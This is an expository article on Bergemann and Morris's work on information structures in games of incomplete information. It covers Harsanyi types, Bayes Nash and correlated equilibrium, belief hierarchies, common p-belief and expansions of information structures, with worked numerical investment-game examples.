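# Information structures, expansions and robust predictions in games of incomplete information: the work of Bergemann and Morris

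## Games in which players do not know the payoffs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on others' choices as well as his own. A theorist describes a game by listing the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each one gets from every combination of actions. In a game of incomplete information, the players lack part of that description. For example, two producers may set prices without knowing each other's costs, or bidders may compete for an offshore oil tract without knowing how much oil lies under it. What a player does then depends on his information about the payoffs, on what he thinks the others know, and on what he thinks they think he knows.

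Someone predicting behaviour in a game from outside often doesn't know what the players know. An economist studying the oil auction can read the rules of the sale and estimate from past sales how often similar tracts turn out rich. He will rarely learn what each bidder's geologists reported, let alone what each bidder thinks the rival geologists reported. Dirk Bergemann, an economist at Yale, and Stephen Morris, then at Princeton, built a body of work on this problem. In *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* (2013), they observe that the outcome of a game is very sensitive to such information, even though it is in the players' minds and may have no observable counterpart. They therefore separate the part of a game that an analyst can hope to measure from the part he can't, and ask which outcomes remain possible when the players may know more than he supposes.

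### Types

Game theorists made little progress with incomplete information before the late 1960s, and Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed an infinite regress. Take two producers who each know their own payoffs but not the other's. The first producer's choice depends on what he expects the second's payoffs to be, on what he expects the second to expect about his own, and so on without end. (Economists now call the whole sequence a belief hierarchy.)

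Harsanyi avoided this problem by putting everything a player privately knows and believes into one object, the player's type. Before play starts, a lottery picks a type for each player. Everyone knows the odds of the lottery, but each player sees only his own type and uses conditional probability to work out the others' likely types. The odds and the types determine every layer of the regress of beliefs about beliefs, so nobody has to write it down.

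Harsanyi's types described players' circumstances as well as their information, so a producer's type included his costs and financial resources along with his information about his rival. If no player knew a payoff parameter, Harsanyi averaged over it at the outset, which removed it from the model. This is harmless if the players' information is fixed, but it is a bad idea if we want to know what would happen if they learned more, because the new information might be about that parameter.

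### The basic game and the information structure

*Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) therefore splits a game of incomplete information into two parts and represents the unknown payoff parameter explicitly as a "payoff state". The survey *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) gives the definitions in the following form.

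The basic game has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions Aᵢ for each player i, and a finite set Θ of payoff states. It also includes a payoff function uᵢ for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of a state and an action profile (one action per player), and a prior ψ shared by all players, which is a probability distribution over Θ that gives every state positive probability. The basic game does not specify what any player has learned about the state.

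The information structure supplies that account. It consists of a finite set Tᵢ of types for each player and a map

π: Θ → Δ(T),

where T is the set of type profiles (one type per player) and Δ(T) is the set of probability distributions over T. So for each state θ there is one distribution, and it is a distribution over whole profiles: π(t | θ) is the probability that the players have the types t = (t₁, t₂, …) when the state is θ. It is tempting to think of an information structure as a list saying how well informed player 1 is, how well informed player 2 is, and so on. That list would leave out how the players' information hangs together, which in a game can matter as much as its accuracy.

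Bergemann and Morris note that Olivier Gossner had already separated the information structure from the rest of the game. His *Comparison of information structures*, a 1996 working paper published in a journal in 2000, compares two information structures by determining, for each game in a very broad class, which outcomes each structure could support. This comparison only makes sense if an information structure can be defined independently of any one game and combined with different games.

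Here is a basic game small enough to work by hand. Bergemann and Morris (2017), in *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness*, define a "simple coordination game" in which two players each choose whether to invest. Investing costs c whatever happens, and it brings back x, a larger number, if the state is good and the other player invests too. Let c = 1 and x = 3, and let the state be good with probability 1/4 and bad with probability 3/4. The payoffs to a player are then:

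| | Good state, other invests | Good state, other does not | Bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Do not invest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a player assigns probability p to the state being good and the other player investing. His expected payoff from investing is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so investing is worthwhile only if p is at least 1/3.

In the noisy structure, each player privately sees a signal, g or b, which is correct (g in the good state, b in the bad one) with probability 3/4. The two players' signals are independent given the state. Each player's type is the signal they see, so each has two types, and π has two columns, one for each state. Multiplying each column by the prior probability of its state gives the joint probability of that state and each signal pair.

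| Signals of players 1 and 2 | π given good | π given bad | Joint probability with good | Joint probability with bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g, g | 9/16 | 1/16 | 9/64 | 3/64 |
| g, b | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/64 | 9/64 |
| b, g | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/64 | 9/64 |
| b, b | 1/16 | 9/16 | 1/64 | 27/64 |

### What a type believes, and what it is best for him to do

A player who knows his own type can use the joint probabilities to form a belief about everything he doesn't know, which is the state and the other players' types. This is his interim belief (interim because he has seen his own type but not the outcome). Write t₋ᵢ for the types of everyone except player i. Bayes' rule gives

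pᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) = ψ(θ) π(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ | θ) / Σ ψ(θ′) π(tᵢ, t′₋ᵢ | θ′),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all states θ′ and all types t′₋ᵢ of the others, and so equals the overall probability of type tᵢ.

In the noisy structure, player 1 sees g with probability 9/64 + 3/64 + 3/64 + 9/64 = 24/64. The good state accounts for 12 of those 24 parts, so after g he thinks the state is good with probability 1/2. He sees b with probability 40/64, and the good state accounts for 4 of those 40 parts, so after b he thinks the state is good with probability 1/10. He also has beliefs about the other player's signal. After g he assigns probability 9/24 = 3/8 to the state being good and the other player also having seen g. He needs this probability if he expects the other player to invest only after seeing g.

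A strategy for player i, written βᵢ, tells him which action to take for each type he might have. A Bayes Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies in which every type of every player does as well as he can given his interim belief and the others' strategies. In symbols, for every player i, every type tᵢ and every alternative action aᵢ′,

Σ pᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) uᵢ(βᵢ(tᵢ), β₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ Σ pᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ′, β₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), θ),

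with both sums over the others' types and the states. (Players may also randomise, in which case every action they use with positive probability has to pass the test.)

In the null structure nobody learns anything, so each player has a single type and his interim belief is the prior. Even if he were certain that the other would invest, the probability that the state is good and the other invests would be only 1/4, and investing would lose him 1/4 on average. So in the only equilibrium, nobody invests.

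In the noisy structure a player who sees b still stays out, because investing would succeed with probability at most 1/10, below the 1/3 he needs to break even. If a player who sees g expects the other to invest after g, investing succeeds with probability 3/8 and earns him 3 × 3/8 − 1 = 1/8 on average. So there is an equilibrium in which each player invests exactly when he sees g. There is also one in which nobody ever invests, since investing alone always loses money, and a third in which each player invests with probability 8/9 after seeing g, which makes the other indifferent after g.

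An analyst who knew the payoffs and the prior would therefore still need to know the information structure to predict investment. Under the null structure, he should predict no investment. Under the noisy structure, at least one player may invest with probability 36/64, and both invest with probability 12/64.

Knowing how accurate each player's signal is would not be enough to predict play either. Suppose both players see the same signal, a single draw that is correct with probability 3/4. Each player is as well informed about the state as before, assigning probability 1/2 to the good state after g and 1/10 after b. But a player who sees g now knows that the other saw g, so the probability that the state is good and the other saw g rises from 3/8 to 1/2. With the payoffs above, this only makes investing after g more attractive. If the reward for joint success falls from 2 to 1.5, however,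 the threshold rises from 1/3 to 2/5, which lies between 3/8 and 1/2. Investing after g is then an equilibrium when the signal is shared, but no one invests in equilibrium when the signals are separate draws. The two structures differ only in how π distributes probability over pairs of signals.

All the beliefs in these examples come from a common prior, a single distribution over states and type profiles, which here is the product of ψ and π. Assuming a common prior restricts which beliefs the players can hold. Suppose neither player receives any information, player 1 believes the state is good with probability 1/2, player 2 believes it is good with probability 1/4, and each is certain of the other's belief. Each can still choose sensibly given his beliefs, but no single distribution yields both. Harsanyi worked mostly with beliefs that do have a common source, which he called mutually consistent,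 and treated the inconsistent case as an extension.

### When the players do know the payoffs

Information matters even if there is only one possible state and everyone knows the payoffs, because players may still be unsure what the others will do. Two ideas about such games also apply, with changes, to games of incomplete information.

Correlated equilibrium is due to Robert Aumann, who introduced it in Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. Imagine a mediator who picks an action profile at random from a distribution σ that the players know, and privately tells each player his own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player who hears his recommendation, and assumes that the others will follow theirs, would rather do something else:

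Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0 for every player i and all actions aᵢ and aᵢ′,

with the sum over the others' actions a₋ᵢ. These inequalities are linear in σ, which makes correlated equilibria easier to compute than Nash equilibria (profiles in which the players choose independently and each does his best against the others).

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates the idea with the game of chicken. Two players each choose to yield or to dare. If both yield they get 6 each, if both dare they get 0, and if one dares while the other yields, the darer gets 7 and the yielder 2. Suppose the mediator picks each of the three profiles other than "both dare" with probability 1/3. A player told to dare knows that the other will yield, so daring gives him 7 and yielding 6. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely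 to yield or dare, so yielding gives him 4 on average and daring 3.5. Both therefore obey, and each expects 5. The game has three Nash equilibria, with payoffs (2, 7), (7, 2) and (4⅔, 4⅔), and no lottery over the three gives both players 5.

No mediator is necessary. In Aumann's 1974 version, each player observes something about a random event and acts on it as he likes, which yields the same distributions over actions as a mediator would. His main theorem in 1987 shows that if players share a common prior, each maximises expected payoff given their information, and all this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), then their actions must follow a correlated equilibrium distribution.

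Aumann defends the common prior by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. He also shows what happens without a common prior, using the zero-sum game below, in which the column player pays the row player the number shown.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Centre | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

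With a common prior, the only correlated equilibrium is top and left. If the players may hold different priors over the mediator's recommendations (a subjective correlated equilibrium), they can stay in the lower right block. Each then believes he will win 9 two times in three, so each expects to gain 3, even though the game is zero-sum. Aumann takes this as evidence that dropping the common prior hides the conflict of interest that game theory is supposed to analyse. Someone who thinks people do bet against each other simply because their opinions differ could equally read the example as describing them.

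Correlated rationalizability is a weaker requirement. *Informational Robustness and Solution Concepts*, a set of lecture slides by Morris (2017), defines it by repeated deletion. The first round starts with all actions and deletes every action that is not a best response to any belief about what the others will do. Each later round does the same, allowing only beliefs about the remaining actions, until no more can be deleted. "Correlated" means that a player may believe his opponents' actions are linked, which matters only with three or more players. In the investment game, the first round deletes "invest" for a player who knows that the state is bad. If both players know that it is good, both actions survive, since each is the best reply to itself. In Aumann's zero-sum game, all six actions survive.

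Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) proved in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* that correlated rationalizability is equivalent to a posteriori equilibrium, a stricter form of subjective correlated equilibrium in which a player must act optimally after every signal, even one to which he assigned zero probability beforehand. Bergemann and Morris (2017) interpret this theorem and Aumann's as describing what can happen when an analyst has not ruled out that players see signals unrelated to payoffs. Equilibrium play can then produce any correlated equilibrium distribution if the players share a prior over those signals, and any rationalizable action if their priors may differ.

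## How types represent beliefs about beliefs and common knowledge

To find an equilibrium in the noisy structure, it was enough to know what each player believes about the state and the other player's signal. Nobody had to work out what player 1 thinks player 2 thinks player 1 thinks. But player 1 does have such a belief, and others beyond it without end, and a small table of conditional probabilities fixes them all. Dividing the joint probabilities by the probability of player 1's own signal gives his interim beliefs:

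| Player 1 sees | Good, other saw g | Good, other saw b | Bad, other saw g | Bad, other saw b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| b | 3/40 | 1/40 | 9/40 | 27/40 |

Player 2's table is the same with the roles exchanged. A type space consists of a set of types for each player and one such row of probabilities for each type. The rows here come from a common prior, but a type space doesn't need one. For example, two players could each have a single type and assign different probabilities to the good state.

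### From a table to a hierarchy

A player's first-order belief is his belief about the state. The first two entries in each row add up to the probability already found for the good state, which is 1/2 after g and 1/10 after b.

Player 1's second-order belief is about the state and player 2's first-order belief together. Player 2 assigns probability 1/2 to the good state if he saw g and 1/10 if he saw b, so player 1 only has to work out how likely player 2 is to have seen each signal. After g, he thinks player 2 saw g with probability 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. After b, that probability is 3/40 + 9/40 = 3/10. So a player who sees g thinks the other is equally likely to assign 1/2 or 1/10 to the good state, while a player who sees b gives these two possibilities probabilities 3/10 and 7/10.

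The second-order belief also includes how the state and the other player's belief are correlated, which these numbers leave out. After g, player 1 assigns probability 1/2 to the good state and 1/2 to player 2 having seen g. If the two were independent, he would assign 1/4 to both being true. The table gives 3/8, since player 2 is more likely to see g when the state is good.

Third-order beliefs work the same way. After seeing g, player 1 assigns probability 1/2 to player 2 having also seen g, in which case player 2 assigns probability 1/2 to player 1 having seen g. Player 1 assigns the remaining 1/2 to player 2 having seen b, in which case player 2 assigns a probability of only 3/10 to player 1 having seen g. The two rows are enough to compute beliefs of every higher order.

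Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, give the general recursion for a finite type space. With pᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) again standing for the interim belief of type tᵢ, the first-order belief is

hᵢ¹(θ | tᵢ) = Σ pᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ), summed over all types t₋ᵢ of the others.

Now suppose that we have worked out everyone's beliefs up to order k, and let η be one possible list of such beliefs for the other players. Then

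hᵢᵏ⁺¹(η, θ | tᵢ) = Σ pᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ), summed over those t₋ᵢ whose beliefs up to order k are η.

The belief hierarchy of type tᵢ is the sequence (hᵢ¹, hᵢ², hᵢ³, …). Each order of belief depends on the other players' types only through their lower-order beliefs. If two types of player 2 have the same beliefs up to order k, we add the probabilities player 1 assigns to them when computing player 1's belief of order k + 1.

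### The universal type space

Harsanyi showed how to get from types to hierarchies. To go the other way, we start with a hierarchy and look for a type that has it. Such a type can exist only if the hierarchy's orders agree with each other. For example, if player 1's second-order belief gives total probability 1/2 to the good state, his first-order belief must do so too. Game theorists call a hierarchy coherent if its orders agree in this way. They also require each player to be certain that the others' hierarchies are coherent, to be certain that the others are certain of this, and so on.

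Even a coherent hierarchy is awkward to work with. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* by Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024) describes the spaces in which the successive orders of belief lie. With two payoff states, a first-order belief is a number between 0 and 1. A second-order belief is a probability distribution over pairs consisting of a state and such a number, and a third-order belief is a distribution over a space that contains those distributions. To calculate an expected payoff, a player needs a single distribution over everything he doesn't know. *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* explains that hierarchies do not at first appear to have that form, which held back the study of games with incomplete information for a long time.

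Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, proved that for every coherent hierarchy of player i, there is exactly one probability distribution over the payoff states and the other players' complete hierarchies that agrees with that hierarchy at every order. Conversely, every such distribution belongs to exactly one hierarchy, and the correspondence is continuous in both directions. The finite orders therefore determine player i's beliefs about the others' complete hierarchies, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on, so we don't need to add them separately.

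A complete hierarchy can therefore serve as a type. The universal type space is the collection of all coherent hierarchies, each with its distribution over the state and the other players' hierarchies. Mertens and Zamir also showed that games with finitely many states of the world can approximate any game of this kind.

Ely and Pęski (2006), in *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability*, note that the construction needs some mathematical structure on the set of payoff states. Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet found that without this structure there can be coherent hierarchies that no type space contains. This problem does not arise when the set of states is finite.

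### Common knowledge and common certainty

The theorem on correlated equilibrium assumes common knowledge, which Aumann (1976) had defined in *Agreeing to Disagree*. Facts usually become common knowledge through public events. If an auctioneer announces the reserve price in a room full of bidders, each bidder hears it and sees the others hear it.

Aumann used the definition to prove that if two people share a prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. So two uninformed players who assign 1/2 and 1/4 to the good state, each certain of the other's view, cannot have a common prior. In the noisy structure, players can end up with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/10 because neither knows the other's probability.

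Most recent papers in this literature write "common certainty" instead of "common knowledge". Dekel and colleagues explain that philosophers reserve "knowledge" for true beliefs, whereas game theorists had been using the word for any belief held with probability 1. Suppose that each of two investors has a single type, which assigns probability 1 to the good state. Each is then certain that the state is good, certain that the other is certain, and so on. If the state is bad, they have common certainty of something false, which is not knowledge. They behave the same way in either state because players act on their beliefs, so "certainty" is the more accurate word for what the theory uses.

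With a common prior, the distinction between certainty and knowledge hardly matters. If a type assigns probability 1 to an event, the prior gives probability 0 to that type occurring without the event. Morris (1999) proves in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* that common certainty and Aumann's common knowledge coincide if the prior gives every state positive probability.

### Do the players know the table?

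In the noisy structure, every combination of a state and two signals has positive probability, so no player is ever certain of the state or of the other's signal. But the players are commonly certain of the table. Player 1 can work out what player 2 believes only if he knows that player 2's signal is correct with probability 3/4, and working out higher-order beliefs also requires player 2 to know that player 1 knows this. A natural objection is that real investors don't know how good each other's information is.

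If players are unsure about the information structure, the standard approach is to include that uncertainty in their types. Suppose player 2's source of information fails half the time, independently of the state and the signals, and only player 2 notices when it fails. We then give player 2 a third type, "no signal", which makes the table larger. A player 1 who sees g now assigns probability 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16 to the state being good and player 2 having seen g.

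This changes the outcome of the investment game, where a player needs a 1/3 chance of success to invest. A player 2 without a signal thinks the state is good with probability 1/4, so he stays out. Player 1 can then expect success with probability at most 3/16, so he stays out even after g, and so does player 2. The equilibrium in which both invest after g no longer exists, although player 1's signal is as accurate as before.

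The objector can reply that the players now have to know the failure rate. We could add types for players with different opinions about the failure rate, but the objector could then raise the same objection about the odds of those types. The universal type space is supposed to end this argument. Each of its types is a complete hierarchy of beliefs, which already determines what the player believes about the state and the others' hierarchies, so there is no separate table about which he could be mistaken. Ely and Pęski report that game theorists have understood the construction this way. They cite a 1993 paper in which Brandenburger and Dekel suggest that it provides what Aumann had assumed, a state space that describes the world completely.

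Faruk Gul argued in 1998 that hierarchies fit better than type spaces with Leonard Savage's view of probability as personal judgement. Aumann replied that the two are equivalent, so one can use whichever is more convenient. Dekel and colleagues make a more modest case for small tables, arguing that a type space may describe an actual information structure or only the parts of the players' outlook that the modeller thinks relevant.

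### Possible, probable and certain

Common certainty is a demanding condition, and investors who will act on a probability of 1/3 don't need it. Bergemann and Morris build weaker versions from operators on events. An event is a set of combinations of a state and a type for each player. For example, "the state is good" and "the state is good and player 2 saw g" are both events.

For two players i and j, Bergemann and Morris write Bᵢ(E) for the set of player i's types that think E possible, meaning that they assign it a probability above zero. The event E is a common possibility for player i if he thinks E possible, thinks it possible that E is true and player j thinks E possible, and so on:

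Cᵢ(E) = Bᵢ(E) ∩ Bᵢ(E ∩ Bⱼ(E)) ∩ Bᵢ(E ∩ Bⱼ(E ∩ Bᵢ(E))) ∩ …

In the noisy structure, the good state is a common possibility for every type, because no type assigns probability zero to anything. The same is true in the null structure. The definition also allows the event to differ between players. In a trade, for example, player 1 may care whether the price will rise and player 2 whether it will fall. Player 1 then has to think it possible that the price will rise, and possible that it will rise while player 2 thinks it may fall, and so on.

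The p-belief operator replaces "above zero" with a threshold. Bᵢᵖ(E) is the set of player i's types that assign E a probability of at least p, and E is repeated common p-belief for the types in

Cᵢᵖ(E) = Bᵢᵖ(E) ∩ Bᵢᵖ(E ∩ Bⱼᵖ(E)) ∩ Bᵢᵖ(E ∩ Bⱼᵖ(E ∩ Bᵢᵖ(E))) ∩ …

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced common p-belief in 1989, and the repeated version is in Monderer and Samet (1996), *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information*. It is called "repeated" because the event E appears again at every step. At the second step, player i has to assign probability p to the joint event that E is true and player j believes it.

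Checking infinitely many conditions would be tedious, but there is an equivalent fixed-point form. Find the largest sets of types F₁ and F₂ for which

F₁ ⊆ B₁ᵖ(E ∩ F₂) and F₂ ⊆ B₂ᵖ(E ∩ F₁).

In words, every type in F₁ assigns probability at least p to the event that E is true and player 2's type is in F₂, and the same holds with the players exchanged. Then F₁ and F₂ contain exactly the types for which E is repeated common p-belief.

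A type in F₁ gives E probability at least p, so it meets the first condition on the list, as does every type in F₂. The type in F₁ therefore also gives probability at least p to E being true and player 2 meeting the first condition, which is the second condition on the list. Repeating the argument gives the rest of the list. For the other direction, we remove the types that fail each condition in turn. If there are finitely many types, this process must stop, and the remaining sets satisfy both inclusions.

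Now let E be the good state and p = 1/3 in the noisy structure. A player who sees b assigns the good state probability 1/10, which is below 1/3, so b is eliminated at the first step. A player who sees g assigns probability 1/2 to the good state and 3/8 to the event that the state is good and the other player also saw g. Both are at least 1/3, so g remains. F₁ and F₂ therefore contain only g, and the good state is repeated common 1/3-belief only for a player who sees g.

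The comparison of 3/8 with 1/3 also determined whether investing after g was an equilibrium. If p rises to 2/5, type g still meets the first condition, because 1/2 is more than 2/5, but fails the second, because 3/8 is less than 2/5. No type is left, which is also why nobody invested when the reward for joint success fell to 1.5.

The repetition of E matters because plain common p-belief requires only that both players assign E probability at least p, that both assign probability at least p to this, and so on. When both players have seen g, each assigns probability 1/2 to the good state and 1/2 to the other having seen g. The good state is therefore common 2/5-belief but not repeated common 2/5-belief. The repeated version is the relevant one for investors, because an investment pays off only if the state is good and the other player also invests.

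The gap between common p-belief and repeated common p-belief closes as p approaches 1. If a player assigns probability at least p to each of two events, he assigns probability at least 2p − 1 to both occurring, so Morris points out that common p-belief implies repeated common (2p − 1)-belief. For example, an event that is common 0.99-belief is also repeated common 0.98-belief.

Another natural-looking definition has a more serious flaw. An event is iterated p-belief if each player p-believes it (assigns it probability at least p), p-believes that the other p-believes it, p-believes that the other p-believes that he p-believes it, and so on. At p = 1 this is the same as common certainty. Morris gives an example with six equally likely states in which an event is iterated 0.6-belief but not common 0.6-belief. Player 1 can tell apart the groups {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}, and player 2 can tell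 apart {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}. The event is {1, 2, 3}, and the true state is 3.

In state 3, player 1 is certain of the event, and player 2, who thinks the state is 1, 3 or 4, gives it probability 2/3. Player 2 also gives probability 2/3 to player 1 believing the event, which holds in states 1 and 3, and to player 1 believing that player 2 believes it, which holds in states 3 and 4. These probabilities all exceed 0.6, as do those for longer chains of beliefs, so the event is iterated 0.6-belief. But both statements about player 1 are true only in state 3, to which player 2 gives probability 1/3. The event is not common 0.6-belief in state 3 or in any other state.

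### What hierarchies leave out

A player's hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs can leave out information that could affect how he plays, even though the universal type space contains every coherent hierarchy. Ely and Pęski give an example. Two states are equally likely. Each player privately sees a sign, + or −, and each sign is equally likely. The signs match in state 1 and differ in state 2.

| Signs of players 1 and 2 | Joint probability with state 1 | Joint probability with state 2 |
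|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1/4 | 0 |
| +, − | 0 | 1/4 |
| −, + | 0 | 1/4 |
| −, − | 1/4 | 0 |

Whether a player sees + or −, he assigns probability 1/2 to each state. The other player is certain of this, and so on at every order. The null structure leads to the same hierarchies, even though anyone who saw both signs in this structure would know the state.

Game theorists call types like these redundant. Liu (2009), *On redundant types and Bayesian formulation of incomplete information*, calls a structure redundant if two types of the same player have the same belief hierarchy, and non-redundant otherwise. Despite the name, the extra types affect the possible outcomes in some games.

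In *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Morris and Ui (2026) discuss a game in which each of two players chooses α or β. Both get 1 if their actions match in state 1 or differ in state 2, and otherwise both get 0. In the null structure, every pair of actions gives both players 1 in exactly one of the two equally likely states, so each player expects 1/2 whatever they do. With the signs, each player can choose α after + and β after −. Their actions then match exactly when their signs do, which is in state 1, so both always get 1. Since 1 is the highest payoff in the game, this is an equilibrium, and the best equilibrium payoff rises from 1/2 to 1.

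The signs help the players in a way that a shared lottery could not, because the pair of signs depends on the state, even though neither sign does so alone. A mediator who picked the players' actions at random without knowing the state could help them in the game of chicken, but not here, where every pair of actions succeeds with probability 1/2.

The signs can also change which actions the players take. In Ely and Pęski's own game, the players have two actions like α and β, which pay each of them 1 if they coordinate correctly and −10 if they don't, and a safe action that pays 0. Without the signs, trying to coordinate yields at best (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5 on average, so both play safe. With the signs, there is an equilibrium in which they always coordinate correctly and never play safe.

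This weakens the standard answer to the objection about common knowledge. If the universal type space describes the players' information, then players in this game who are commonly certain that the states are equally likely must play safe. Using the universal type space is harmless if we care only about what players believe about the state, but Ely and Pęski point out that it rules out some behaviour that ordinary type spaces allow.

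Ely and Pęski respond by enlarging the hierarchies. They ask what a player would believe about the state if he learned the other's type, and start from his probabilities for the possible answers. With the signs, he expects to become certain of state 1 or certain of state 2, each with probability 1/2. In the null structure there is nothing to learn, so he is certain that he would go on assigning 1/2 to each state. They then build beliefs about beliefs on this new first order. In two-player games, they prove, two types have the same rationalizable actions in every game if and only if they have the same enlarged hierarchy. (Their version of rationalizability lets a player think that the other's action depends on the other's type, but not on the state in any further way.)

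Liu argues that redundant types change predictions only because the players are uncertain about something that the analyst has left out of the payoff states. In the example, that could be player 1's sign. If we count it as part of the state, a player 1 who sees + is certain that the sign is +, and one who sees − is certain that it is −. A player 2 who sees + thinks that either the payoff state is 1 and player 1's sign is +, or the payoff state is 2 and the sign is −. All the types now have different beliefs, so none is redundant. Liu proves that such an extension is possible for any redundant structure that meets a mild condition. He concludes that an analyst should use a non-redundant structure unless he believes that he has misspecified what the players are uncertain about. This advice is sensible, but the analyst can't observe what the players are uncertain about.

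One can also keep the payoff states fixed and separate beliefs from coordination. Liu (2015), in *Correlation and common priors in games with incomplete information*, shows that every information structure splits into a unique non-redundant structure and a unique correlating device that is uninformative to each player on his own. The matching-signs structure splits into the null structure and the pair of signs, an example of a payoff-irrelevant expansion. An analyst can either leave the device in the information structure and look for Bayes Nash equilibria, or describe only the belief hierarchies and let the equilibrium concept supply the correlation. Bergemann and colleagues take the second approach in their main analysis and show how their results carry over to the first.

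## Expansions: giving players extra signals

An analyst may be confident that each of the two investors has seen a noisy signal but unsure whether either has seen anything else. One investor may have commissioned a market study, or the two may have shared what they know. The analyst can allow for this by adding signals to the noisy structure, which produces an expansion of that structure.

The same doubt arises when economists estimate what it costs firms to enter a market. They usually assume that each firm observes a random shock to its own profit and learns nothing about its rival's. *Estimating Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (Koh, 2022) assumes only that each firm observes its own shock. The firm may also know something about its rival's shock, in a form the economist can't specify.

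### Adding signals under a common prior

Each player i keeps his type tᵢ and also observes a signal sᵢ from a finite set Sᵢ. For every type profile t and state θ, there is a probability distribution λ(s | t, θ) over signal profiles s = (s₁, s₂, …). In the expanded structure, player i's type is the pair (tᵢ, sᵢ), and the probability of a profile of pairs is

π*(t, s | θ) = π(t | θ) λ(s | t, θ).

Summing over all the signal profiles gives π(t | θ), so the players' original types are exactly as likely as before. Conversely, we can write any joint distribution over types and signals that has π as its distribution over types in this form, by taking λ to be the conditional probability of the signals given the types and the state.

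Suppose the two investors share their types, so that each player's extra signal is the other's type. If both saw g, they think the state is good with probability 9/12 = 3/4, and investing together earns each of them 3 × 3/4 − 1 = 5/4 on average. If only one of them saw g, that probability is 3/12 = 1/4, which is below the 1/3 they need to invest, so both stay out. Without the exchange, in one equilibrium each player invested whenever he saw g, and one of them invested alone with probability 24/64. After the exchange, the equilibrium with the most investment has both investing when both saw g and neither investing otherwise, so nobody invests alone.

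In this example λ depends on the types but not on the state, because the players only pass on what they already know. A market study would make λ depend on the state. If both players instead saw the result of a coin toss, λ would depend on neither the types nor the state.

### Starting from nothing

Every information structure is an expansion of the null structure. To obtain a given structure, let the extra signals be its types and let λ be its π. For the noisy structure, λ gives the pair (g, g) probability 9/16 in the good state and 1/16 in the bad state, and gives every other pair the same probability as π does.

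A player's type in the expanded structure is a pair such as (null, g). The first part never varies, so we can drop it and recover the noisy structure. An analyst who doesn't want to assume anything about the players' information can therefore start from the null structure, whose expansions include the players' actual information structure.

This only works because λ may depend on the state, even if nobody in the game knows it. Otherwise the null structure could only be expanded with lotteries unrelated to the state. The slides *Incomplete Information Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2011), which contain an early version of the definition, give an example with one player and two equally likely states. One action pays him 2 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the other always pays 0. Without information he takes the first action and gets 1/2 on average. If a signal reveals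 the state, he takes it only in the first state and gets 1 on average.

The slides contrast this with older definitions of correlated equilibrium for games of incomplete information, which Françoise Forges had catalogued in 1993. Under a condition called join feasibility, a mediator can use only the players' combined information, so he could not help the single player at all. The difference disappears if we add a dummy player who observes the state and has nothing to choose. Signals can depend on the state without anyone knowing it. In their survey, Bergemann and Morris compare the person who supplies the signals to a doctor, who can choose a test without knowing the patient's condition, even though the result depends on it.

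Every structure is an expansion of the null structure, but given two structures, neither need be an expansion of the other. The noisy structure and the shared structure, in which both investors see the same draw, are an example. The noisy structure isn't an expansion of the shared one, because in any expansion of the shared structure each investor is certain of the draw the other saw, and in the noisy structure neither is ever certain of the state or of the other's signal. The shared structure isn't an expansion of the noisy one either. In the noisy structure, two independent signals of g together raise the probability of the good state to 3/4, and further signals can't lower that figure on average, but in the shared structure the investors' combined information never raises it above 1/2.

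### When players disagree about what a signal means

So far all players have agreed on λ. In their paper on belief-free rationalizability, Bergemann and Morris drop this assumption and give each player i his own map

φᵢ: T × Θ → Δ(S),

where S is the set of signal profiles. Player i thinks that φᵢ(s | t, θ) is the probability of the signals s when the types are t and the state is θ. After seeing sᵢ, he updates by Bayes' rule as before, using φᵢ in place of λ:

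pᵢ(t₋ᵢ, s₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ, sᵢ) = pᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) φᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ | t, θ) / Σ pᵢ(t′₋ᵢ, θ′ | tᵢ) φᵢ(sᵢ, s′₋ᵢ | tᵢ, t′₋ᵢ, θ′).

A strategy now assigns an action to each pair (tᵢ, sᵢ), and in equilibrium that action must be a best response to the other players' strategies given these beliefs. The original type space need not have a common prior.

For example, suppose the investors start with no information, so each gives the good state probability 1/4. A newspaper columnist then predicts the state. Player 1 thinks the columnist is right with probability 3/4, and player 2 thinks he is wrong with probability 3/4. When the columnist predicts a good state, player 1's probability for it rises to 1/2 and player 2's falls to 1/10. Each knows the other's view and keeps his own. Aumann's theorem on agreeing to disagree rules this out for people with a common prior, but these players share a prior only about the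 state, not about the columnist's accuracy.

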